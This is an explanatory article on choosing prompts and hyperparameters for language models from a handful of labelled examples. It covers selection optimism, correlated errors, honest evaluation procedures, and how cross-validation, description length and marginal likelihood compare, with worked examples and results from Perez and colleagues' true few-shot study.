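# Selecting prompts, hyperparameters and reward models from a handful of labelled examples

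## What it means to select a model with few labels

Model selection means using data to choose one model, or one way of setting up a model, from several candidates. The data are usually labelled examples, which are inputs, such as customer messages, that a person has paired with correct outputs, such as "complaint" or "no complaint". Two candidates may be the same large language model, a program that continues text, with differently worded prompts, the written instructions people use to steer it. Candidates may also differ in a hyperparameter, which is a setting, such as the number of training steps, that someone chooses before training starts. They can also be reward models, which score an AI system's outputs as people would, or whole systems from different companies.

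Comparing candidates requires a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so accuracy is the share of answers with a loss of 0. Log loss also accounts for the model's confidence. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, which is 0.11 for a probability of 90%, 0.69 for 50% and 2.30 for 10%.

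Selection means choosing one of several candidates, and assessment means estimating how well the chosen one will do on new data. The validation set contains the examples used to score candidates and choose among them. Held-out examples are used for neither training nor selection, so they remain suitable for assessment. With ten thousand labels, it is easy to set aside separate examples for training, validation and assessment. With five to a hundred, every label kept for assessment is one fewer for selection, so it is tempting to use the same labels for both. Labels can be this scarce because experts' time is expensive, or because people can seldom check the work at all.

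### Three settings called "few-shot"

Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of examples, which are often placed in the prompt when the learner is a language model. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers used the term for three situations that involve very different amounts of data. In each, the aim is to find the learning algorithm (the model, its hyperparameters and its prompt) with the lowest expected loss, averaged over possible training sets and new examples.

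In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the developer has small training and validation sets from many other tasks, chooses an algorithm that does well across them, and applies it to the new task. This works to the extent that the tasks resemble one another. In tuned few-shot learning, the model learns from only a few examples of a single task, but the developer uses a large validation set from that task to choose the prompt and settings. In true few-shot learning, the developer has only the few given labels and must base every choice on them.

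Perez and colleagues argued that the tuned version hardly deserves its name. Anyone with a large validation set could have trained on it, so the fair comparison is with ordinary supervised learning on the training and validation examples combined. One of their examples is CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images to text, which had a high "zero-shot" accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet. The published code showed that CLIP's developers had tuned its prompts and label names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images, and they credited prompt tuning alone with a 5% gain in accuracy. Perez and colleagues also doubted papers that described their hyperparameters as educated guesses, since it is hard to see how anyone could design an elaborate training method without looking at validation results.

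### Two prompts and ten labels

Suppose prompt A labels 80% of all messages correctly, prompt B labels 70% correctly, and someone who knows neither figure tests both on ten labelled messages. Suppose also that the two prompts' errors are independent. The number of messages A labels correctly then follows a binomial distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 1.3, and the number for B follows one with mean 7 and standard deviation 1.4. A therefore scores higher than B 60% of the time, the two tie 18% of the time, and B scores higher 22% of the time.

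With ten labels, and a coin flip to settle ties, the better prompt is chosen about 69% of the time. The expected true accuracy of the chosen prompt is then 77%, two points higher than if the choice were made with no labels. The gain is small because the true gap between the prompts is 10 points, while the standard deviation of the measured gap is 19. Choosing the better prompt about 95% of the time would take roughly a hundred labels, or about four times as many if the gap were half as wide.

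Log loss nearly eliminates ties, since two prompts almost never give exactly the same probabilities, and Perez and colleagues used it partly for that reason. But it measures something slightly different from accuracy, so a prompt can have lower log loss than another and still make more mistakes.

### The best of twelve equal prompts

Suppose we score twelve prompts on ten labels each, and all of them are exactly 70% accurate, again with independent errors. It doesn't matter which one we choose, because they are equally good. But there is a 29% chance that at least one prompt gets all ten right and a 57% chance that the top score is nine. The best score averages 91%, which is 21 points above the winner's expected accuracy on new messages. This excess is the selection optimism, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The best score already averages 78% with two such prompts, and it rises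 to 84% with four and 98% with fifty.

A short formula gives the rough size of the effect. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, put the optimism for $M$ equally good prompts scored on $k$ examples at about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log M}{k}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single example and the logarithm is the natural one. Its form comes from a standard argument. Treat each score's error as normal with standard deviation $s=\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. For any positive $t$, the exponential of $t$ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials for all $M$ errors, and the expected value of that sum is $M e^{t^2s^2/2}$. Taking logarithms (Jensen's inequality allows it) shows that the expected largest error is at most $\log M/t + ts^2/2$. The best choice of $t$ is $\sqrt{2\log M}/s$, which turns this limit into $s\sqrt{2\log M}$.

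The formula gives an upper bound, which is loose for a dozen candidates. With $\sigma=0.46$, twelve prompts and ten labels, it gives 32 points, which would put the winner's average score at 102%. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that the square-root expression holds only for large numbers of candidates. For four candidates it gives 1.67 standard deviations, but the exact average for the maximum of four normal errors is 1.03. For twelve, the exact value is 1.63 instead of 2.23, which lowers the predicted optimism to 24 points. The true value is 21 points, slightly lower still, because ten-question scores are not normally distributed and cannot exceed 100%.

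The formula still describes the most important effects correctly. Optimism falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so a hundred labels would still leave about 7 points of optimism in the twelve-prompt case. Optimism also grows very slowly with the number of candidates, so cutting the list from twelve to six reduces it much less than one might hope.

Selection also inflates scores in practice. Hu and Tang ran loops in which a language model rewrote its own instructions, four rewrites a round, and kept whichever version scored best on a fixed selection set. The final score on that set exceeded accuracy on held-out examples by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 examples, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The effect appears even on large benchmarks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a leaderboard of 173 systems on the 500 programming tasks of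 SWE-bench Verified and estimated that selection inflated the leaders' 79.2% by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the record score during 2025 were smaller than that.

### What shared examples change

The assumption of independent errors fails for real candidates, because a message that one prompt mislabels is often a hard one that other prompts are likely to mislabel too. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models agree substantially even on questions that both get wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. Different prompts for the same model should, if anything, produce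 even more similar errors.

*Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) explains why this overlap shrinks the optimism. When all candidates answer the same questions, the error in each score has two parts. The first is shared by all candidates, for example because the ten messages happened to be easy. It moves every score up or down together, so it does not affect which candidate comes first, and it averages out to zero. The second is the candidate's own luck, and only this part raises the expected highest score. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, the second part has variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/k$, and the optimism shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of one half, the optimism given by the normal approximation falls from 24 points to 17.

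Measured inflation can be far lower than the formula predicts. Zhang and Zhao audited their own tool for automatic model choice, which had been reporting the best of dozens of test scores. The formula predicted 1.30 points of inflation, and they measured 0.27. Part of the gap comes from their definition of inflation, which compares the top score with that of an already well-chosen candidate. Li and Long scored 64 prompts on 64 examples of a task that sorts bank customers' queries. Their bound on the average optimism was 18 percentage points, but they observed 2.3 with one model and 2.8 with another. They attribute the shortfall to shared queries, correlated errors and real differences in quality. With one of the models, the prompts' true error rates ran from 9% to 37%, and the worst prompts had no chance of winning by luck. The bound also uses $\sigma=0.5$, the largest value possible for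 right-or-wrong scoring. A prompt with 10% errors has $\sigma=0.3$, which alone lowers the bound from 18 points to 11. Twelve equal prompts with independent errors are therefore close to a worst case, and the formula is best used as a screen for leads smaller than its value, which could be luck.

The same overlap makes ranking easier. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of the difference between two scores on the same $k$ questions as

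$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{k}.$$

When two models are tested on separate sets of questions, the covariance term is zero and the comparison is noisier. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than a hundred thousand pairs of models to find how large the term is in practice. As a rule of thumb, when both models answer the same questions, the difference between their scores has about the same variance as one model's score alone. This is half the variance that independent errors would give, and corresponds to a correlation near one half.

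With that correlation, in the earlier example of an 80% and a 70% prompt scored on ten shared messages, the better prompt leads 64% of the time, ties rise to 24%, and the worse prompt leads only 12% of the time instead of 22%. About fifty labels now distinguish the prompts as well as a hundred would without the correlation. Sharing examples requires no extra labels, so there is little reason ever to score candidates on different ones. However, it does not solve the problem of many comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their order hold up only when the analysis accounts for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

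### An honest procedure

Honest selection means counting every label used in any decision, reporting every candidate tried, and not presenting the winner's selection score as its expected performance.

Perez and colleagues recommend counting every labelled example that helped to settle the prompt, the training objective, the model architecture or the way the model generates text. They also warn against using hyperparameters from earlier papers on the same benchmark, because these may have been tuned on its validation examples, in which case the selection relies on labels that were not counted. Reporting the number of candidates lets a reader work out how much luck may have contributed to the winner's result. This requires some planning, as Zhang and Zhao had not logged the number in their original runs and had to estimate it afterwards.

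The cleanest way to correct the winner's score is to score the winner again on fresh labels. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, split the labelled data into three parts. Researchers write and revise prompts freely on 10–20% of the data, freeze the list, compare every prompt on the same 40–60%, and score the winner on the remaining 20–30%. With a hundred labels this is workable but rough, since if a prompt is 80% accurate, an estimate of its accuracy from 25 held-out labels has a standard error of 8 points. With ten labels, only two or three are left for the final score, which is too few for a meaningful assessment.

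One can use all ten labels by setting one aside, choosing the prompt on the other nine, scoring that prompt on the tenth, and repeating until each label has been set aside once. In the case of twelve equal prompts, this gives 70% on average, which is correct, but any single run is very noisy. Fang and colleagues see less benefit in such nested schemes for prompts than for models retrained on each split, because a fixed prompt gives the same answers whichever labels are set aside. That is true of each prompt, but the winning prompt can still change from one round to the next, and the scheme is needed to remove the winner's luck from its score. If the estimate is still too noisy to be useful, it is honest to report the chosen prompt and the number of labels and candidates behind the choice, without an accuracy figure.

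### Three families of method

So far each candidate's score has been a count of correct answers, but there are other ways to score candidates with a few labels. Cross-validation scores a candidate on each part of the data after it has learned from the other parts. Minimum description length selects the candidate that would let someone transmit the labels in the fewest bits. Bayesian methods begin with a prior, which is a set of weights on parameter values or candidates fixed before anyone sees the labels. They favour the candidate that gave the data the highest probability on average under those weights. In an overview of model selection, Guyon, Saffari and colleagues (2010) treat cross-validation and the complexity penalties that come from performance bounds or Bayesian priors as parts of one field.

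All three have to draw on the same few labels. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as low bias, because a search over many candidates can overfit a noisy criterion just as training can overfit a noisy sample. Perez and colleagues found that, with five examples per task, cross-validation and description length both chose prompts only slightly better than those chosen at random.

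## Ten answers scored by cross-validation, description length and marginal likelihood

Suppose a model given a certain prompt answers ten yes/no questions and gets seven right. It may only be guessing, since a fair coin gets seven or more right 17% of the time. We can compare two hypotheses. Under "guessing", the prompt's accuracy is exactly 0.5. Under "unknown accuracy", it is an unknown number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Both hypotheses assume the ten answers are independent.

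A model with unknown accuracy $\theta$ can always fit the answers at least as well as guessing does. If $\theta=0.7$, the observed sequence of right and wrong answers has probability $0.7^7\times0.3^3=0.0022$, more than twice its probability under guessing. This comparison is unfair because we picked 0.7 after seeing the answers. All three methods correct for this, and with ten answers the size of the correction decides the result.

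### Marginal likelihood

The Bayesian correction is to average the probability of the data over a prior $\pi(\theta)$ instead of taking its highest value:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\int_0^1 p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Guessing has no parameter to average over, so its marginal likelihood is $0.5^{10}=1/1024$, or 0.00098. For unknown accuracy, start with a uniform prior, which gives every accuracy the same weight. The integral is then

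$$\int_0^1\theta^7(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta=\frac{7!\,3!}{11!}=\frac{1}{1320}\approx0.00076.$$

The ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, is 1.29 in favour of guessing. Only accuracies between 0.5 and about 0.86 make these answers more probable than guessing does, and the uniform prior puts 64% of its weight outside that range. An accuracy of 0.2, for example, gives the answers a probability of 0.0000066.

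The uniform prior is the Beta distribution with $a=b=1$, where the Beta density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. Someone who expects most prompts to do little better or worse than chance might choose Beta(10,10), which puts about two-thirds of its weight between 0.39 and 0.61. This raises the marginal likelihood of unknown accuracy to 0.00105 and reverses the result under the uniform prior, with a Bayes factor of 1.07 in favour of unknown accuracy over guessing. A prior that is uniform from 0.5 to 1, which only rules out accuracies below chance, also reverses the result, with a marginal likelihood of 0.00134.

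None of these verdicts is strong. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the posterior probability of guessing is 56% with the uniform prior and 48% with Beta(10,10). Mattei (2019) warns in *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* that a badly chosen prior can ruin a comparison between models even with a very large sample, whereas the prior's influence on a parameter estimate tends to fade as data accumulate.

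### Description length

The problem becomes one of compression if a sender has to transmit the correct labels to a receiver, and both already have the ten questions and the prompt's answers. On a yes/no question, the sender only needs to transmit whether the prompt was right, because the receiver can work out the label from that.

A code matched to a probability distribution $P$ uses $-\log_2 P$ bits for each message, ignoring rounding. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains the link by noting that few messages can have short codewords, just as few can have high probabilities. At most two messages can have a one-bit codeword, and at most two can have a probability of one half or more. Guessing gives each answer a probability of one half, so each takes one bit and the total is 10 bits, the same as sending the labels without the prompt.

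When the accuracy is unknown, the sender can use a two-part code, which first describes a hypothesis $H$ and then uses it to describe the data $D$, for a total length of $L(H)+L(D\mid H)$. The number of right answers has eleven possible values, so stating it takes $\log_2 11=3.46$ bits. Encoding the answers with a code matched to an accuracy of 0.7 takes another 8.81 bits, for a total of 12.27 bits.

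This code wastes bits because its second part reserves codewords for sequences with six or eight right answers, even though the receiver already knows there were seven. A better second part specifies which of the 120 possible arrangements of seven right answers occurred. That takes 6.91 bits and brings the total to 10.37. This total is exactly $-\log_2$ of the marginal likelihood under the uniform prior, which is $1/(11\times120)=1/1320$.

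The choice of code matters as much as the choice of prior did. If the sender and receiver had agreed to allow only the accuracies 0.5 and 0.7, stating which one applied would take one bit, and the total would be 9.81 bits, which beats guessing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) says a main problem with the two-part code is that the method does not prescribe how to encode the hypothesis. The sender and receiver must also agree on the code before seeing the data. Otherwise, as the tutorial notes, they could always assign a one-bit codeword to whatever sequence had occurred. The tutorial shows that almost any fixed code leads to the right model given enough data, but it offers no clear principle for designing a code that works well on small samples.

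*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes normalized maximum likelihood, a code that doesn't require choosing a prior. It assigns each possible sequence its probability under the accuracy that fits that sequence best, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all sequences. For ten answers the sum is 4.66, which adds 2.22 bits to the 8.81, for a total of 11.03. The code minimizes the worst-case number of extra bits relative to the best accuracy in hindsight. Here it favours guessing by a wider margin than the uniform prior does.

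### Predicting each answer from the earlier ones

A prequential code needs no separate description of $\theta$. The sender and receiver both predict the next answer from the ones already sent, use that prediction to encode or decode it, and then update. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that this avoids having to decide how precisely to state a parameter.

The prediction rule needs some care. If the first two answers are right, the raw frequency gives a wrong answer a probability of zero, and the log loss is infinite when one comes. Grünwald and Roos therefore recommend smoothing the frequency. With a Beta$(a,b)$ prior, the Bayesian prediction is already smoothed. After $m$ answers, of which $r$ were right, the probability that the next is right is

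$$\frac{r+a}{m+a+b}.$$

Suppose the answers came in the order right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right. The uniform prior gives these ten outcomes the probabilities

$$\frac12,\ \frac23,\ \frac14,\ \frac35,\ \frac46,\ \frac27,\ \frac58,\ \frac69,\ \frac3{10},\ \frac7{11}.$$

The numerators multiply to $7!\,3!$ and the denominators to $11!$, so the product is again $1/1320$. If the three wrong answers had come first, the fractions would differ, but their product would be the same.

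The agreement follows from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the parts before it. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The left side is minus the log marginal likelihood, and the right side is the prequential sum of log losses. For the uniform prior, both are 7.19 in natural logarithms, or 10.37 bits. The two sides are exactly equal when the predictions come from Bayesian updating. Any other rule for sequential prediction also defines a probability for the whole sequence, as Grünwald and Roos note, but that probability may not be the marginal likelihood under any prior.

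### Cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each answer from the other nine. Its average log loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log p(y_i\mid\text{all the other answers}).$$

For guessing, every term is $\log 2$, so the score is 0.693. With the uniform prior, when we leave out one of the right answers, six of the remaining nine are right and the prediction is $7/11$. When we leave out a wrong answer, two of the remaining nine are wrong, and the probability of a wrong answer is $3/11$. The average loss is

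$$\frac{7\log(11/7)+3\log(11/3)}{10}=0.706,$$

which is worse than guessing. With Beta(10,10), the probabilities become $16/29$ and $12/29$ and the score falls to 0.681, which is better than guessing. Cross-validation therefore flips with the prior as well. It may look free of priors, but with nine training labels the prior still shapes every prediction.

| Hypothesis | Marginal likelihood | Prequential description length | Leave-one-out log loss |
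|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.00098 | 10.00 bits | 0.693 |
| Unknown accuracy, uniform prior | 0.00076 | 10.37 bits | 0.706 |
| Unknown accuracy, Beta(10,10) prior | 0.00105 | 9.90 bits | 0.681 |

Marginal likelihood and description length always give the same ranking, since description length is minus the base-2 logarithm of marginal likelihood. Leave-one-out cross-validation can give a different one. With a Beta(2.5,2.5) prior, the unknown-accuracy model has a slightly better leave-one-out score than the guessing model (0.690 against 0.693, where lower is better) but a slightly lower marginal likelihood (0.000973 against 0.000977).

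### Marginal likelihood as cross-validation at every training size

Grünwald and Roos describe the prequential score as leave-one-out cross-validation with "cross" replaced by "forward". The exact relationship is a theorem, which Fong and Holmes (2019) proved in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*. Leave-$p$-out cross-validation holds out every possible set of $p$ labels in turn and predicts them from the other $n-p$. Write $S(p)$ for the resulting average log probability per held-out label. The theorem states that

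$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_{p=1}^{n}S(p).$$

The proof averages the prequential sum over every possible order of the $n$ labels. Each sum equals the log marginal likelihood, which does not depend on the order, so their average does too. This average can also be computed one position at a time. Across all orders, each label appears in position $i$ equally often, and every possible set of $i-1$ other labels comes before it equally often. The average for position $i$ is therefore the average log probability of one label given $i-1$ others, which is $S(n-i+1)$. Adding these averages over all positions gives the theorem.

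The table below shows this for the seven-of-ten example with the uniform prior. The third column gives the losses for the order used earlier, and the fourth gives the average over all orders, which is the leave-$p$-out loss.

| Answers already seen | Next answer | Log loss in this order | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | right | 0.405 | 0.729 |
| 2 | wrong | 1.386 | 0.733 |
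| 3 | right | 0.511 | 0.731 |
| 4 | right | 0.405 | 0.727 |
| 5 | wrong | 1.253 | 0.723 |
| 6 | right | 0.470 | 0.719 |
| 7 | right | 0.405 | 0.714 |
| 8 | wrong | 1.204 | 0.710 |
| 9 | right | 0.452 | 0.706 |
| Total (before rounding) | | 7.185 | 7.185 |

Leave-one-out uses only the last entry in the fourth column, 0.706, while the marginal likelihood uses the whole column. Half of the marginal likelihood's total comes from predictions based on four labels or fewer. The first entry uses no labels, so it scores only the prior. The next few are worse than the 0.693 of a fair coin because, with a uniform prior, early evidence shifts the predictions too far. A single right answer raises the predicted chance of another to two-thirds.

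Porta Mana (2019), who derived the same identity independently in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, thinks it is good to include these early predictions because we usually care how a hypothesis relates to small collections of data as well as to the whole. Fong and Holmes doubt that a model should score lower because an analyst found it hard to specify a prior, or because it predicted badly from a handful of labels.

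Their main example is a regression with 100 data points, in which the true model is a straight line. With moderate priors on the coefficients, the marginal likelihood favoured the true model. With an extremely wide prior, it favoured a line with no slope, at a log score of −158.8 against −160.8, and widening the prior further could make the error arbitrarily large. A uniform prior on an accuracy can't cause such a large error, because accuracy has to lie between 0 and 1. Similar sensitivity to the prior is a worry when people use marginal likelihood to choose neural networks.

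Fong and Holmes propose training on part of the data before scoring starts, and adding up only the leave-$p$-out scores with larger training sets. In their regression, this identified the straight line even with the very wide prior. This approach doesn't help much with ten answers. If we start scoring after five labels, the uniform prior's total loss is 3.57, still worse than the 3.47 for guessing. Mattei cautions that related methods, which turn some of the data into a prior for the rest, are inadequate for small samples.

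I would choose between the scores based on how the candidate will be used. If it will learn from all ten labels before anyone relies on it, its performance after nine labels is more relevant than its performance after one. The early predictions matter more if it will have very few labels to learn from in future.

### Frozen prompts

So far we have used the labels to update our estimate of the prompt's accuracy, not the prompt itself. Many practical comparisons involve no learning at all. For example, someone may have several fixed prompts for a fixed model, which assigns a probability to "yes" and to "no" for each question.

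Let $q_i$ be the probability that a frozen prompt gives to the correct label of question $i$. Seeing other labels does not change it, so

$$p(y_i\mid\text{any other labels})=q_i.$$

Leave-one-out then gives a total log loss of $\sum_i-\log q_i$, and the prequential sum is the same, term by term. There is no parameter to average over, so the marginal likelihood is the product of the $q_i$, and its negative logarithm is the same sum. Leave-$p$-out also gives the same average log loss for every $p$.

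For instance, if the prompt puts 80% on each of its ten answers and seven are right, all three methods give a total log loss of $7\log(1/0.8)+3\log(1/0.2)=6.39$. If it puts 90% on each answer, the total is 7.65, which is worse than the 6.93 from guessing, even though the answers are the same.

This assumes, as Fang and colleagues do in their argument about nested schemes, that the model always gives the same output for the same input. If it samples its answers, scores will also vary between runs, but that variation is unrelated to the choice among the three methods. When all candidates are frozen and log loss is the criterion, the methods must select the same candidate, with the same selection optimism. A cleverer formula based on the same log losses would not help, although more labels would.

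The scores differ once a candidate learns from the labels, because the methods then test it after training on different numbers of labels. A candidate learns from the labels when someone puts labelled examples into the prompt, adjusts the model's probabilities to fit the labels, or trains a neural network. Computing a neural network's prequential score requires retraining it as labels arrive.

They also separate when someone puts a prior or a code length on the prompts themselves. Grünwald and Roos give the general rule, which is to choose the candidate $c$ that minimises

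$$-\log\pi(c)-\log p_c(y_1,\dots,y_n),$$

where $\pi(c)$ is the candidate's prior weight. With twelve prompts and equal weights, naming one costs 3.58 bits whichever it is, so the ranking stays the same. Suppose instead that a plainly worded prompt gets half the weight and eleven elaborate variants share the rest. The plain prompt then costs 1 bit and each variant 4.46. A variant wins only if it makes the ten labels more than eleven times as probable as the plain prompt does. Ordinary cross-validation has no corresponding term.

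A prior like this can be a sensible defence against choosing a prompt that scored well by chance, but it is easily made too strong. Ten yes/no labels take only 10 bits to send directly, so a prompt whose own description takes more than 10 bits can never shorten the total message. Encoding prompts letter by letter would therefore make the selection largely favour short prompts.

### Why BIC is unsafe with ten labels

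The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, is a popular shortcut that needs no explicit prior. For a model with $k$ fitted parameters it is

$$\mathrm{BIC}=-2\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid\hat\theta)+k\log n,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the best-fitting parameter value and lower scores are better. The idea is that with a lot of data, only parameter values within a distance of roughly $1/\sqrt n$ of $\hat\theta$ fit well. Averaging over the prior therefore multiplies the best-fit probability by something proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ for each parameter, which adds $\tfrac12\log n$ to minus the log probability. Doubling this gives the penalty in the formula. BIC drops the terms that do not grow with $n$, including the height of the prior at $\hat\theta$.

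In the example, $\hat\theta=0.7$ and the BIC for unknown accuracy is $12.22+2.30=14.52$. Guessing has no fitted parameter and scores 13.86, which is lower and therefore better. Halving the scores puts them on the same scale as the log marginal likelihoods. BIC's 7.26 is fairly close to the exact 7.19 for the uniform prior, but it is 0.40 above the 6.86 for Beta(10,10). Guessing and Beta(10,10) differ by only 0.07, so BIC's error is almost six times the difference it is used to measure.

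Mattei explains that this error does not generally shrink as $n$ grows. It becomes harmless in large samples because the difference in fit between a good model and a bad one grows roughly in proportion to $n$. With ten labels, that difference can be too small to outweigh the error. Using BIC also amounts to choosing a particular prior without saying so, because BIC is most accurate for a prior that carries about as much information as one observation.

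The approximation gets worse when $\hat\theta$ is near 0 or 1. Had the prompt answered all ten questions correctly, $\hat\theta$ would be 1, and BIC would imply a marginal likelihood of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. The exact value under the uniform prior is $1/11$, or 0.09. BIC's derivation assumes that the best-fitting value lies well inside the range, but a perfect score puts it at the upper end. BIC is unnecessary for right-or-wrong answers because the exact integral is a ratio of factorials.

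### Shrinking a raw score

The formula for predicting the next answer also gives an estimate of the prompt's accuracy. After $r$ right answers out of $n$, the average of $\theta$ under the updated weights, called the posterior mean, is

$$\frac{r+a}{n+a+b}=\frac{n}{n+a+b}\cdot\frac rn+\frac{a+b}{n+a+b}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the raw score and the prior mean, in which a Beta($a,b$) prior counts as much as $a+b$ extra answers. Seven out of ten becomes 67% with the uniform prior, which counts as two answers, and 57% with Beta(10,10), which counts as twenty.

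Shrinking scores like this can offset much of the winner's curse. In the earlier example of twelve prompts that were all 70% accurate, the best score on ten labels averaged 91%. With a prior centred on 70% and worth twenty answers, the winner's estimate averages 77%, so the overestimate falls from 21 points to 7. If the prior has the same strength but is centred on 50%, the estimate averages 64%, which is 6 points too low. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the target towards which scores are shrunk. Hierarchical models estimate both the target and the strength of shrinkage from all the candidates' scores together.

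When every prompt has the same prior and the same number of labels, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, because a prompt with more correct answers always has a higher posterior mean. Shrinkage improves the estimate of the selected prompt's accuracy, but it doesn't make the best prompt more likely to be selected.

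## Choosing a prompt from five examples

Cross-validation and description length can select different prompts when the prompts include labelled examples. Perez and colleagues tested both methods in that setting, with five labelled examples per task.

The main test used LAMA, a collection of facts stored as triples such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Each of its 41 relations was a separate task. A prompt for the place-of-birth relation is an unfinished sentence like "The birthplace of Dante was", which the model completes with one word from about 20,000 candidates. The test left out facts that were easy to guess from the name, such as which company created the Apple Watch. Each relation had 12 prompts on average and at most 16. One was the benchmark's handwritten prompt, and the rest were phrasings mined from Wikipedia or paraphrases made by translating a prompt into another language and back.

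They ran nine models with between 82 million and 175 billion parameters: DistilGPT-2, four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3. The five solved examples came before each new question and used the same wording. Because the order of the examples can change the answer, they averaged every score over all 120 possible orders.

### One pass or five

A forward pass is one run of the model over a text. These models read from left to right, so a single pass gives the probability of every word given the words before it. A pass over five solved examples gives the probability of the first label with no earlier examples, the second after one example, and so on up to the fifth after four. The sum of the five labels' log losses is the prequential description length for that order of the examples.

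Leave-one-out predicts each label from the other four examples. In any one order, only the last label has four examples before it, so the method takes five passes, each ending with a different example. When scores are averaged over all 120 orders, leave-one-out needs no extra passes, because each example comes last in 24 of them. Perez and colleagues also measured test accuracy in the same 120 passes, by adding one new question to the end of each.

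The two methods did about equally badly in practice, although leave-one-out seems better suited here because the prompt will eventually be used with all five examples.

### What five examples bought

The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and they closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. At the midpoints of those ranges, the whole gap would be about 8.6 points and the average gain over a random pick about 2.6. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice.

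The gain was also unreliable. For most model sizes, cross-validation beat the average prompt about 56% of the time, and description length did so about 55% of the time. There was a 27% chance of losing about 13 points. With the largest GPT-3, the chosen prompt was 40 points worse than average 5% of the time.

These figures slightly overstate what a perfect choice could have achieved. The "best" prompt was the one with the highest accuracy on 120 test questions, so its score partly reflects luck. If prompts' errors have a correlation of one half, a rough calculation suggests that this luck adds one or two points to the gap. By the same calculation, the noise in a prompt's measured lead or deficit is only about 3 points, so the 13-point losses are real.

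### More examples, more computation and more caution

Perez and colleagues tried to improve prompt selection by raising the number of examples in steps from 5 to 40. They used 120 random orders of the examples and only models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and saw no consistent improvement. They also varied the number of forward passes used to compute each score. Accuracy levelled off after about one pass for description length and one pass per example for cross-validation, so computation was not the limiting factor.

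The last remedy was a conservative form of cross-validation, which penalises prompts with unstable scores:

$$\mathrm{CV}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CV}]+\alpha\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{CV}]}.$$

The mean and variance are taken over random factors such as the order of the examples, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the choice more cautious. With the largest GPT-3, the prompt chosen by ordinary cross-validation beat the average prompt 50% of the time, and the one chosen with $\alpha=2$ did so 51% of the time. The small gain is unsurprising, because the spread across orders of the same five examples is a poor guide to how the score would change with a different five.

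### Other tasks and other criteria

The results were similar on three classification tasks. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. CB is similar but allows a third answer, "neither". In WiC, the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Although there were only three prompts to choose from for RTE and CB and four for WiC, the selected prompt almost always did worse than the best one. Prompts chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt 1% to 83% of the time on CB and 38% to 82% of the time on WiC, depending on the model. On CB, the largest GPT-3 had a 20% chance of losing 15 points.

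However, WiC is a poor test of selection. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) tried 20 prompts on it, and the best reached only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing, so there was hardly a good prompt to select.

In an appendix, Perez and colleagues test other criteria on LAMA. One weights each prediction according to how many examples came before it, a compromise between description length and cross-validation. Another scores the probability of the inputs as well as the labels. A third, Bayesian cross-validation, treats each order of the examples as a separate model. It starts with equal weights on all orders, raises the weights of those that made the training labels more probable, and predicts the held-out label with the weighted average of their predictions. All of them chose prompts about as accurate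 as ones picked at random.

The paper includes a Bayesian method, but a narrow one. Its prior covers the orders of the examples and not the prompts, so it can't encode a belief that some prompts are more likely to be good. The paper also doesn't rank prompts by marginal likelihood, although the sum that normalises the method's weights is proportional to it.

### Is selection a fundamental roadblock?

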